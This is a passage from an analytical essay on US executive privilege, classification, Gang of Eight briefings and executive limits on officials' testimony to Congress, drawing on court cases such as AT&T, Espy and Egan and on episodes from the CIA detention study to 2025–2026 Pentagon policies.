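*United States v. AT&T* came closer to such a dispute. A House subcommittee was investigating the executive's warrantless wiretaps, allegedly conducted for national security. It subpoenaed AT&T for the FBI's letters requesting the company's help with the wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from complying. The appeals court denied that the executive has "absolute discretion in the area of national security", because the Constitution also gives Congress powers over war, the armed forces and treaties.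 It also denied that Congress's power to investigate was absolute. The court declined to choose between the two sides and told them to keep negotiating. They eventually agreed that subcommittee staff could read unedited memoranda about the wiretaps and report orally to members, while the department kept the documents.

*In re Sealed Case* (1997), usually called *Espy*, clarified when the privilege for presidential communications applies. President Bill Clinton had asked White House lawyers to investigate Mike Espy, the agriculture secretary, and later withheld 84 of their documents from a grand jury. The appeals court held that the privilege can cover papers the president never saw, provided that close White House advisers or their senior staff wrote them, or asked for and received them, while preparing advice for the president. A prosecutor can overcome the privilege by showing that the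 papers probably contain important evidence that is not available elsewhere. The privilege does not cover staff in other agencies. In 2004 the same court applied this limit even to pardons, which only a president can grant, so Justice Department papers on pardons that never reached the White House got only the weaker protection for internal deliberation.

None of these rulings settles what a president must give Congress during a war. As of 2014, the Congressional Research Service counted only four lawsuits between Congress and the executive over executive privilege, and only two had produced a decision on the merits. The congressional subpoenas that the Supreme Court considered in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) sought information about Donald Trump's personal finances, and he had not claimed executive privilege. According to Shaub, no president between Watergate and 2020 formally claimed the privilege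 over military or national security information, and the closest claims concerned diplomacy.

### Five grounds for refusal

The executive now divides the privilege into five grounds. John F. Kennedy told Congress in 1962 that only the president could formally claim any of them against Congress, and that has been the rule since. In lawsuits, government departments can raise equivalent privileges themselves. Courts apply a separate test to each, broadly as follows.

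| Ground | What it covers | Strength in court | What overcomes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military and diplomatic secrets | Information that would endanger defence, intelligence or negotiations | Strongest, and often described as absolute | Almost nothing in a private lawsuit, but the *AT&T* court rejected an absolute claim against Congress |
| Presidential communications | Entire documents by or for the president and close White House advisers, before or after a decision | Strong, because it rests on the Constitution | A specific need for important evidence unavailable elsewhere, or sharing the document too widely |
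| Deliberative process | Advice and drafts from any agency before a decision, but usually not facts | Fairly weak | A sufficient need, reason to suspect misconduct, or the agency's adoption of the advice as policy |
| Open investigations | Evidence, informants and prosecutors' plans | Uncertain, because there are few rulings | Traditionally the end of the case, though the executive now claims closed cases too |
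| Legal advice | Confidential exchanges with government lawyers, and their preparation for lawsuits | Absolute for confidential advice, weaker for preparation | Adoption of the advice as policy, or, for preparation, a substantial need |

If the invented interceptor missile were American, the results of its decoy trials would count as military secrets. The deliberative process privilege would cover the chief engineer's memo but not the hit rate quoted in it, and a court might order the whole memo released if there was reason to think officials had lied about the trials. The presidential communications privilege would apply only if a close White House adviser had asked for the memo to advise the president, which gives an administration a reason to involve the White House early.

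The White House can also claim executive privilege over communications with people outside the government, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (10 August 2026). The communications must relate to official presidential decisions, involve or reflect contact with the president or the president's direct advisers, and stay confidential. This is the executive branch's view of the law, not a court's.

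When the president makes a formal claim against Congress, the executive drops the separate tests for each ground. Shaub explains that it instead expects the committee to meet the "demonstrably critical" standard from the Senate's failed lawsuit. Advice about how to answer a committee's letter then gets as much protection as a war plan. The executive's lawyers have concluded every time that the committee failed the test, reasoning that Congress could in theory legislate without the documents.

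Congress accepts a constitutional privilege for presidential communications, but holds that the other grounds for refusal are rules for courts and cannot override its constitutional power to investigate.

### Accommodation, and refusing without a claim

Because little law governs these disputes, the two branches settle most of them by bargaining, which they call accommodation. A committee typically asks an agency for "all documents and communications" on a subject. Agency lawyers identify the relevant files and, if the files are sensitive, often consult the Office of Legal Counsel and the White House. The agency then replies that it hopes to cooperate but must protect the executive's "confidentiality interests". The committee may narrow its request or threaten a subpoena, and the agency may offer a briefing, redacted copies or a chance to read the documents without keeping them.

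Courts encourage the executive and the legislature to settle disputes over documents themselves. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan told the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to withhold hazardous waste files from a House subcommittee, and the Justice Department asked a court to declare the refusal lawful. The court dismissed the case and told the parties to exhaust every chance of settling, and they later reached a settlement.

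Bargaining favours whoever has the documents. William Rehnquist, who led the Office of Legal Counsel before joining the Supreme Court, wrote in 1971 that the executive had a "headstart" because it only had to keep things as they were. Lawsuits take so long that, according to Shaub, Congress's few successes never gave a final victory to the same Congress that began the inquiry.

An executive can also let the bargaining drag on without claiming privilege. A formal claim needs the president's personal approval, so the president has to take the blame for the secrecy, and Congress gets a definite decision to challenge. A letter citing "confidentiality interests" avoids both. Rozell (2021), in *Executive Privilege*, told senators that Nixon had so discredited the term that Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter relied on other legal grounds for secrecy where they could. Clinton's White House created a category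 of documents "subject to a claim" of privilege, which let it withhold them before he had made a claim. Trump used a "protective" privilege to stop aides from testifying, on the grounds that they might reveal something privileged.

### Is the privilege too broad, or a myth?

Shaub, who worked on oversight disputes in the Office of Legal Counsel, argues that the executive has abandoned the 1792 test. As late as 1982, Reagan told agencies to consider whether releasing the information might significantly impair national security, internal deliberation or another constitutional duty. Shaub argues that officials now ask only whether a document fits one of the five grounds, and assume that disclosing any document that fits would do harm. A request for all communications on a subject will nearly always include somebody's advice, so officials can object to nearly any request.

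The executive has added what Shaub calls "prophylactic" doctrines, rules meant to prevent disclosure before the president has decided whether to claim privilege. In 2004 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Congress could not give employees a right to hand over privileged information without permission. In 2019 it concluded that Congress could not make officials testify without an agency lawyer present, because a witness might reveal something privileged. Under another such doctrine, the executive claims that close presidential advisers need not appear at all.

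A committee can in principle overcome a formal claim of privilege by showing enough need, but Shaub points out that it cannot overcome a preventive rule, however great its need. The executive therefore gets more protection when the president has not claimed privilege. Shaub would let presidents withhold particular information from Congress only after publicly finding that disclosing it would do concrete, identifiable harm, and never in an impeachment. Under this standard, a president could still withhold the decoy results, but could not withhold the engineer's memo merely because advisers in general need to speak freely.

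Shaub concedes that Congress helped cause the problem, since some committees wanted political ammunition more than help with legislation. The doctrine is also harsher than everyday practice. Mascott, who also worked in the Office of Legal Counsel, says in *Oversight and Executive Privilege in the Context of Separated Powers* (2021) that the executive often gives Congress extensive information without claiming privilege. But that cooperation is voluntary, and an executive can withdraw it when a request becomes embarrassing.

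Mascott thinks the argument should start with Congress's power to request information. Because the power to investigate is only implied, a committee must connect its request to a power that the Constitution does give Congress, such as legislating or impeaching. Privilege matters only after the committee has made that connection. *Mazars* supports this for subpoenas seeking a president's information, and Washington made a similar argument in 1796. For strategic decisions, though, the connection should be easy to show, because Congress has the power to declare war and fund it.

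Mascott also reports the executive's view that the national security ground gives "absolute protection" and the law enforcement ground gives nearly absolute protection. This view is hard to reconcile with the *AT&T* ruling and with Mascott's own statement that all the branches agree privilege claims are not always absolute.

Rozell defends a more limited privilege. He argues that presidents need confidentiality, just as judges deliberate in private and members of Congress take confidential advice from their staff. Congress itself has passed laws that let the executive keep some information secret. But Rozell would weigh each claim against Congress's need for the information, and would never allow the privilege to hide wrongdoing or protect a president's political interests. He thinks presidents of both parties have overused it.

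In a 1974 book, Berger called executive privilege a "constitutional myth", pointing out that the Constitution does not provide for it and disputing the historical precedents. Rozell calls the view that no privilege exists mistaken. The Supreme Court also rejected that view in 1974, at least for disputes in the courts, when it found a constitutional basis for the privilege in *United States v. Nixon*. But the Court left open how the privilege applies against Congress, and on that question Berger's criticism of the historical record still has some force. Presidents have refused to hand over documents and Congress has often given in, but this history does not clearly show that presidents had the right to refuse.

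### The boat-strike opinion

On 2 September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said were smuggling drugs. It later extended the strikes to the eastern Pacific. The Office of Legal Counsel set out the administration's legal authority for the strikes in a classified opinion. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the document, dates the opinion to 5 September, three days after the first strike.

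The administration did let members of Congress and their staff read the opinion in mid-November 2025, according to *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, a page by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that brought the lawsuit. That was about ten weeks after the office issued the opinion. Engelmayer also records that members had access, but gives no date. One senator said afterwards that the opinion was "broad enough to authorize just about anything".

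Thirteen Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the administration to declassify and publish its legal basis for the strikes. By then, 21 strikes had killed at least 83 people, according to TRT World's *Senate Democrats press Trump admin to release legal basis*. Members of Congress now objected that the administration was keeping its reasoning from the public. Lawmakers had read that reasoning themselves, but too late to question it before most of the strikes.

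The administration released its opinion on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, much faster. Bertrand and Cohen (2026), in *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn't constrained by US or international law*, reported that lawmakers received it on 13 January 2026 and that the Justice Department published an unclassified version the same day. So an administration can publish legal reasoning about a military operation when it wants to, although the boat-strike opinion may contain more secret information.

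The lawsuit was brought under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The Justice Department refused to release the opinion because it was classified, and also claimed the privileges for presidential communications, deliberative process and legal advice. On 30 September 2026 Engelmayer rejected the deliberative process and legal advice claims because the Defense Department had treated the opinion as its "working law" for the strikes, and an agency cannot use those privileges to withhold the law it applies.

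Engelmayer found that the opinion originally qualified as a presidential communication, but that the government might have lost this protection by sharing the opinion too widely. He wanted a list of everyone who had seen it, which the government could submit to the court confidentially. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) quotes his reasoning that needing to know the limits of his authority does not make a commander a presidential adviser. The government answered that sharing within the executive branch can never end the privilege, and that even a confidential list would violate the separation of powers. On 27 October Engelmayer called both arguments "baseless".

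In November the judge was still considering the claim of presidential privilege, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. By then the department was also using that claim, along with the two weaker ones, to withhold its opinion that Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. If the ACLU wins, the public may get to read the boat-strike opinion, but the ruling will not decide what a president must disclose to Congress.

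Senators may soon have a better way to get it released. TPM's *Why This Trump Lame-Duck Judicial Nomination Could be a Self-Own* reports that Trump is about to nominate Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, as a federal judge, which requires the Senate's approval. When Barack Obama nominated David Barron in 2014, senators demanded a secret opinion Barron had written to justify drone strikes that killed American citizens in Yemen, and the administration handed it over on the eve of the vote.

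## How does classification decide which legislators may know?

Members of Congress who read the boat-strike opinion in November 2025 could not quote it to voters because it was classified. Classification, the marking of information as secret, limits who may lawfully see a document and what they may do with it. Officials classify documents routinely, without the personal approval a president must give to a claim of executive privilege.

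### Who classifies, and who needs to know

American presidents set most secrecy rules by executive order. Franklin D. Roosevelt cited a specific law in his 1940 order on military secrets, but later presidents have relied on their general powers under the Constitution and statutes, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) explains. Congress has mostly accepted this, although it created a separate system for nuclear secrets in the Atomic Energy Act.

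An order that Barack Obama signed in December 2009 lets officials classify information only if they judge that disclosure could damage national security and can describe the damage. "Confidential" means that disclosure could cause damage, "Secret" serious damage and "Top Secret" exceptionally grave damage. The order forbids officials to classify anything to conceal a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment. That rule is hard to enforce when one document contains both a real secret and something embarrassing, as the invented test reports on the interceptor missile do.

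Most people need a clearance to read a classified document. An agency grants one if it decides, after a background check, that the person can be trusted with secrets at a given level. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which under the 2009 order means the executive branch has decided that they require the information for a lawful government function.

Members of Congress need no security clearance. The Constitution fixes the qualifications for their office, and a compulsory clearance would add another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). The executive presumes them trustworthy but still applies the need-to-know test, and agencies typically give access to members of the committee that oversees the programme in question. After Representative Randy Cunningham was convicted of taking bribes, Representative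 Steve Buyer proposed clearances for members of two House committees that handle secrets, on which Cunningham had served. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearances Proposed for Some House Members* objected that this would let a background check override an election. Congress also has no vetting service of its own, so the executive would presumably have decided which members could oversee it.

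The Office of Legal Counsel (1996) concluded that employees may not decide for themselves to give classified information to members of Congress, as Richard Nuccio, a State Department official, had done. It also concluded that the president's control over secrets has "no exception" for Congress. A statement at a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing soon afterwards replied that exclusive presidential control over evidence of misconduct contradicted nearly two hundred years of precedent.

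Congressional staff need clearances, and Congress limits how many can have them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each representative may have only two cleared personal aides. Neither may see Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category that covers intelligence sources and methods. A representative without cleared committee staff to help may therefore have to read a technical intelligence report alone. The watchdog group POGO argues in *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* that inadequate staff clearances weaken lawmaking and oversight.

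Congressional committees also restrict which members of Congress may see classified information. The House Armed Services Committee's rules open its classified holdings to any representative with a need to know. The House Intelligence Committee can deny a representative access, offer only a briefing or forbid notes, and it may limit access at the executive's request.

### What the Egan case decided

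The executive bases much of its claim to control secrets on the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a base in Washington state that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance, citing convictions for assault and illegal possession of a gun, other convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. He lost the job and appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Court ruled on what it called a "narrow question", holding that the law gave the board no authority to review the substance of the Navy's decision on the clearance.

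In *Egan*, the justices wrote that the president's power to classify and control national security information comes primarily from the role of commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Government lawyers have used this passage against Congress ever since, although the case did not concern what Congress may see. Attorney General Michael Mukasey cited it in a 2007 letter to the Speaker of the House. In 2019, a House committee asked how the White House had granted security clearances to President Donald Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, and others. *How the White House Plays Hardball on Congressional Oversight of Security Clearances* (Taylor, 2019) recounts that the White House counsel cited *Egan* in a reply that offered no meaningful information and did not claim executive privilege.

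Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argues that these lawyers misread the case. The Justice Department's own brief had called the issue "one of statutory construction", meaning that it depended on what Congress intended the law to do. The Court also said that judges hesitate to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Fisher reads the famous passage as allowing a president to act where Congress has passed no law, but not to ignore a law it has passed. Egan's lawyer had warned the justices that the government was hiding the statute behind a "cloud called national security".

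Fisher is right about what the Court decided, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never directly ruled on how far Congress may restrict the president's power to classify. Until it does, an agency can cite *Egan* when it refuses to hand over documents, and Congress has to find a way to compel it.

### Telling eight people

Congress has legislated in detail on covert action, meaning operations meant to influence events abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must first determine that the operation supports an identifiable foreign policy objective and is important to national security. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to put this determination in a written "finding" unless the country has to act immediately. The president must then report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence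 committees as soon as possible and before the operation starts.

In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may instead tell only the Gang of Eight, made up of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The president must give the reasons in writing. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to every member of the two committees or tell them all why it has to stay restricted. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces the exception to 1980, when President Jimmy Carter told neither committee in advance about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

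The law also covers cases in which the president tells no legislators beforehand. The president must later inform both full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Notifying eight legislators in advance can therefore keep an operation from the other committee members for longer than notifying none.

None of the eight can veto an operation. They can object to the president in private, and they have some influence over funding, because the CIA usually pays for a new covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. To stop the refill, they would have to persuade colleagues, who would want to know why. The sponsors of the 1980 law meant the eight to decide when the full committees should learn of an operation, but the committees do not appear to have written general rules for that decision. In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to take away the president's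 power to decide when to restrict briefings. The White House threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the written reasons and the 180-day rule.

Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service say that the eight cannot take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss what they hear with committee colleagues. Such limits affected oversight of the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance programme, which President George W. Bush approved in October 2001. Until the programme became public in December 2005, the White House briefed only a handful of members. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not have an aide type the letter. He said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities",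 and he kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope.

When the letter became public, Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chair, answered that senators have plenty of tools for influencing the executive and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Roberts was right that Rockefeller could have protested harder in private, but a bill to stop the programme would have revealed it, and cutting its funding would have needed votes from senators who did not know it existed. In the same month that Bush approved the programme, Congress amended the surveillance law that the programme bypassed, and most members did not know about the bypass.

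The ban on notes caused trouble later, when accounts of a meeting conflicted. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify that part of the programme was legal, and the White House called in the congressional leaders. Alberto Gonzales, who was White House counsel at the time, testified in 2007 that the leaders had agreed the work should continue, but several of the Democrats present disputed this. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2008 that Gonzales had written notes of the meeting at Bush's request, so the executive had its own record of what the leaders had said.

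The surveillance programme may not have qualified for such restricted briefings. Dennis Blair, Obama's first director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that neither the surveillance nor the CIA's detention of terrorism suspects was a covert action. The exception that limits briefings to eight leaders should therefore not have applied to either, as the Federation of American Scientists reported.

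### Does Congress leak?

Presidents defend narrow briefings mainly by arguing that Congress cannot keep secrets. Trump's administration made that argument in June 2025, after American aircraft and missiles struck three Iranian nuclear sites and Trump said they had been "obliterated". The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, drew up an early damage assessment within about a day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the administration posted it on CAPNET, a system for sharing secrets with Congress, late on Monday 23 June. CNN and The New York Times reported parts of it the next afternoon, including the estimate that the strikes had set Iran's programme back only a few months.

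By Wednesday, officials were telling reporters that they would put less on CAPNET. ABC News' *Trump administration plans to limit classified info it shares with Congress* (2025) also described this as a plan, while NOTUS's *Trump Wants to Limit Classified Info Sharing With Congress* quoted a White House official confirming only that the administration was considering it. Officials stressed that the assessment came from one agency, relied on satellite photographs and was made with "low confidence". Those were good reasons to treat it cautiously, but legislators are as able as anyone to take such caveats into account.

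Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, blamed Democrats for the leak. Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025) reported other reactions. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on the House Intelligence Committee and a former FBI agent, said officials who brief Congress are often afraid to speak honestly because they do not trust members to stay quiet. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed that the FBI should investigate the leak but objected to cutting off Congress on "unsubstantiated speculation".

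Nobody quoted offered evidence of who the leaker was. The timing does not identify the leaker either, because the officials who wrote and received the assessment had it at least as early as Congress did. Accusations like this one have been wrong before. In 1987 Oliver North, a White House aide at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair, told Congress that its members had leaked details of the interception of an aircraft carrying the hijackers of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. Newsweek then revealed that North had been one of its sources for the story. Congress does appear to leak sometimes. In June 2002 CNN reported intercepted al-Qaeda messages shortly after the head of the National Security Agency had discussed them at a closed session of the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks. The inquiry's leaders asked the FBI to investigate.

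A few cases are not enough to show which branch leaks more, and leakers rarely confess. The executive has far more potential leakers. About 4.2 million people held clearances in 2019, nearly all of them outside Congress, which has 535 voting members. But most clearance holders never see any particular secret, so the relevant number is how many people already know the one in question.

Suppose again that each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of leaking it. If ten officials know, the risk of a leak is about 10%. Telling eight leaders raises it to about 17%, and telling forty committee members instead raises it to nearly 40%. If 300 officials already know, the risk is about 95%, and telling forty members raises it only to about 97%. A narrow briefing therefore protects a secret only if few executive officials know it. In 1991, Congress said it expected the executive to limit knowledge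 of these operations among its own officials as strictly as it did among legislators. By that standard, briefing only eight leaders is justified for a raid planned by a dozen people, but not for a surveillance programme that runs for four years and employs many people.

### The CIA detention study

Even a whole committee with full clearances can depend on the agency it is investigating. In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to begin the study that became its report on CIA torture. The CIA would not send its files to the Senate. Instead it set up a reading room in northern Virginia and agreed to keep the computer network there separate for the committee's staff. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, described what followed in a Senate speech on 11 March 2014.

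Contractors hired by the CIA read each document before the committee's staff saw it, often more than once, to decide whether it was relevant or might be privileged. The committee eventually received more than six million pages, without an index. In 2010 staff noticed that documents they had already seen were disappearing from the network. The CIA had removed about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May. Feinstein said the agency first denied this, then blamed its computer contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. The CIA apologized. Separately, it held back roughly 9,400 documents while the White House considered whether to claim executive privilege. The White House never made the claim, but the committee still did not receive the documents.

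Staff also found drafts of an internal review that the CIA had prepared for its then director, Leon Panetta. According to Feinstein, the review agreed with some of the committee's harshest findings, which the CIA officially disputed in 2013. Staff took a printed copy of part of the review to a Senate safe because they feared the review would vanish too. In January 2014 John Brennan, by then the CIA's director, told Feinstein that the agency had searched the committee's side of the network to learn how staff had obtained the review. The CIA's acting general counsel also reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

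In July the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files, and Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department prosecuted no one on either side. A review board that Brennan appointed later recommended disciplining none of the five.

The committee had by then voted to publish the study's summary and conclusions, and it had a way to do so without the president's consent. Under Senate rules, the committee can vote to disclose secrets but must notify the president, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The House has a similar rule, which it had apparently used only once by 2023, for a Republican memo on surveillance during the 2016 election. Trump declassified that memo before the House had to vote. The Senate committee instead asked the executive to declassify its summary and then, according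 to the Congressional Research Service, negotiated the redactions with the Obama administration.

The CIA, whose conduct the study criticized, led the review of what the public could read. In the version returned in August 2014, even the committee's pseudonyms for CIA officers were blacked out, so readers could no longer tell whether the same person appeared in several episodes. Republicans won the Senate in November and would take over the committee in January, which gave Feinstein's side a deadline. On 9 December the committee published about 500 pages. The full study, which runs to more than 6,700 pages, remains classified.

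### Reports that were never secret

An executive can also restrict information without classifying it. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new weapons work. The law requires the office to post online the annual reports it sends to Congress. Military Times reported that in 2026 the office removed all its public reports from view, including some that had been online for years, and that readers now need a Defense Department access card to open them on its website.

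A defence official told Federal News Network, a news site, that adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports. The worry is reasonable, because software that combines hundreds of published flaws from many years could show an enemy where to attack, even though a single flaw may reveal little. But removing the old reports does little to prevent this, since any serious adversary has had years to copy them. The argument for withholding new reports is stronger, although the office could instead remove the dangerous details and publish the rest.

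Members of Congress can still receive the reports, so the change hurts outsiders more. Journalists and budget watchdogs used them to warn about failing weapons, one of the few ways anyone outside the government could do so. Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense points to Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system that the Pentagon says will cost about $175 billion. Other estimates go as high as $4.4 trillion over two decades. Murphy expects its space-based interceptors to perform badly in realistic tests.

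The office may also have fewer results to report. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to it, which he said would save money. Its staff fell by about 74% and its budget by nearly 80%, and the Pentagon later asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027. In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, warned that new weapons would reach troops faster than the testers could find their faults. In Dye's disclosure model, the cuts raise *q*, the chance that the executive has no evidence.

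## How do executives limit what officials may tell legislators?

After the Pentagon took down its weapons test reports, a committee could still ask the people who ran the tests how the weapons had performed. An executive that wants to limit their answers can take steps as mild as sending a friendlier witness or as severe as dismissing an official who has already said too much.

Most officials who testify to Congress come without a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *Voluntary Testimony by Executive Branch Officials* (2019) explains that they come because agencies need money from Congress every year and legislators can rewrite the laws that agencies work under. The executive can still bargain over which officials testify and what they will discuss.

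### Choosing the witness and clearing the words

In 2020 the White House stopped Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, from testifying to a House panel about the coronavirus, but let him appear before a Senate committee the following week. The Washington Times' *White House restricts coronavirus task force testimony* (2020) pointed out that Democrats controlled the House and Republicans the Senate. A White House memo also barred members of the coronavirus task force from agreeing to testify without approval from the president's chief of staff.

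An administration can also object to the form of a hearing. Co-Equal's *Trump Administration Oversight Precedents* (2022), a catalogue by a group that advises congressional staff, describes how agencies refused to attend online hearings during the pandemic. Four of them, including the Defense Department, declined to discuss their joint strategy on women, peace and security with a House committee. Senior officials from all four had discussed the same subject at a think tank's online event a few weeks earlier.

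Once the two sides agree on a witness, the executive checks what the witness plans to say. Agencies must send testimony for budget hearings, and most comments on pending bills, to the president's budget office for approval. Its director wrote in 2017 that the aim was an administration that "speaks with one voice". This is reasonable up to a point, since a president's budget would mean little if every agency could argue against it. The prepared statement therefore contains the administration's position. The budget office also tells agencies to give "frank and complete answers to all questions", but a committee that wants the witness's own view has to ask for it.

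The Senate investigated this kind of editing in 1962, although the hearings concerned officers' public speeches rather than their testimony. Senator Strom Thurmond complained that civilian reviewers in the Defense and State Departments were cutting harsh language about communism. A subcommittee under John Stennis obtained marked-up speeches and a list of the reviewers. When Thurmond asked which reviewer had made each change, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to say, and President John F. Kennedy backed him by formally claiming executive privilege.

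Kennedy and McNamara argued that senior officials, not the subordinates who applied a policy, should answer for it. Stennis accepted the claim. In its report, the subcommittee agreed that the government needed to review speeches but criticized the reviewers' inconsistency. It could reach that conclusion without the reviewers' names because it had seen their edits. A committee that receives only the final version of a statement cannot tell what reviewers removed.

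### One office for every conversation

Congress's informal contacts with the armed forces include base visits and calls to each service's legislative affairs offices. Until October 2025, the services and commands managed these contacts themselves, according to AP's *Hegseth changes policy on how Pentagon officials communicate with Congress* (2025).

On 15 October 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered their staff to get prior approval from the Pentagon's central legislative affairs office for all official interactions with members of Congress, even when a member visited a base far from Washington. Reports that Congress requires by law, answers to members' questions, and informal help with drafting bills also had to go through the office. The order covered the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the group of senior officers who advise the president.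 It also covered the civilian heads of the military services and the combatant commanders, who run military operations in a region such as the Pacific or a field such as cyber warfare.

In the memo from the Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, the inspector general is the only official to whom the order "does not apply". The comptroller, who manages the budget, and the general counsel keep their legal powers, but the comptroller's staff must still coordinate with the central office when they deal with the committees that set the budget. Employees also keep their legal rights to contact Congress and report wrongdoing. The memo mostly supports Axios' *Hegseth*, which listed only the inspector general and that office's staff as exempt. Winkie's *Hegseth clamps down on military communications with Congress* also listed the general counsel and the comptroller.

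Hegseth and Feinberg wrote that unauthorized contacts, "no matter how well-intentioned", could undermine the department's goals in Congress. Winkie suggests a more specific motive. Earlier in 2025, the Pentagon tried to cut funding for the Navy's next fighter jet, but the Navy successfully lobbied Congress to save it. A defense secretary who loses that kind of fight has an obvious reason to stop a service from appealing to a more sympathetic Congress.

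Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the change would improve accuracy and did not affect "how or from whom Congress receives information". That is hard to believe, since the order makes nearly everyone ask permission before speaking to Congress. Jack Reed and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the two armed services committees, told CBS News that they feared losing timely information (*Hegseth limits Pentagon officials' interactions with Congress*). George Whitesides, a Democrat on the House committee, said that "Congress decides who Congress will talk to".

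Delays in approving contact with Congress could hurt the Pentagon too. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clamps down on military interactions with Congress*, a congressional aide said that staff writing defence bills sometimes need an answer within minutes. If the answer has to wait for approval, they may accidentally write something that harms the military. CNN (2025) also noted that approving every contact in advance would be hard.

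In *The Stiff Arm Is Out Already*, a note to business clients, the law firm Sheppard (2026) calls the White House's November 2026 rule requiring approval for testimony "unprecedented in modern times" and expects it to greatly slow oversight, because hundreds of officials testify each year. The new rule covers the whole executive branch, while the 2020 coronavirus memo, a partial precedent, covered one task force. The White House will decide which requests are reasonable, and a White House official told Caputo that the process would make sure "reasonable requests are respected".

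The rule applies when an employee would "agree to appear", and most testimony is given by agreement. Committees may therefore have to subpoena officials who used to come when invited. The administration has also begun to threaten legislators. According to Sheppard, a federal prosecutor in Texas told three senators and Robert Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, to preserve their records for a possible criminal investigation of their demands for information.

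### Lawyers and closed doors

Committee staff often question officials in private before a public hearing. In a deposition, the witness answers under oath, and House rules let the witness bring a personal lawyer but not an agency lawyer. Few witnesses will describe a superior's mistakes in front of a lawyer who reports back to that superior. However, the Office of Legal Counsel insisted in a 2019 opinion that agency lawyers be allowed to attend.

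That dispute reached the Pentagon in October 2019, during the House's first impeachment inquiry into President Donald Trump. Laura Cooper, a defence official responsible for Ukraine, was due to answer questions about why the White House had held up military aid. A letter published by Just Security (2019), a website on national security law, cited that opinion and called subpoenas that kept agency lawyers out "legally invalid". Cooper received a subpoena and testified the next day anyway, which shows that the legal argument keeps officials away only if they are willing to rely on it.

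A witness who does appear can say that the answer is secret and must wait for a closed session, which keeps it from the public. Committees often accept this for questions about intelligence, and the Congressional Research Service lists closed sessions among the normal ways to settle a dispute.

In 1951 two Senate committees held closed hearings on President Harry Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur, who had wanted to widen the Korean War by attacking China. A military censor cut secrets from the transcripts before reporters received them. The historian H. W. Brands has argued that these cuts hid the administration's best argument, which was the generals' testimony that American forces, especially the air force, were too weak for a larger war. That testimony would have been useful to China and the Soviet Union, but keeping it secret protected MacArthur's reputation more than Truman's.

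Even in a closed hearing, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, refused to tell Senator Alexander Wiley what had been said when Truman met his advisers on 6 April, five days before dismissing MacArthur. Bradley was willing to explain his own military opinion of MacArthur but would not repeat a confidential conversation with the president. Richard Russell, the Democrat who chaired the hearings, ruled that Bradley need not answer. Wiley challenged the ruling, and the senators upheld it by 18 votes to 8.

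The vote shows only what the committees chose to accept, since they could have voted the other way. But Bradley's distinction has proved useful. In September 2021 General Kenneth McKenzie, who had commanded American forces in the Middle East during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, declined to tell senators what he had advised President Joe Biden. He then gave his own opinion that the United States should have kept about 2,500 troops in Afghanistan, from which the senators could easily guess his advice.

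### Advisers who need not appear

Bradley did appear as a witness, but the executive claims that the president's closest advisers have testimonial immunity, meaning that Congress cannot make them appear at all to discuss their official work. This goes further than executive privilege, which lets a witness refuse to answer particular questions.

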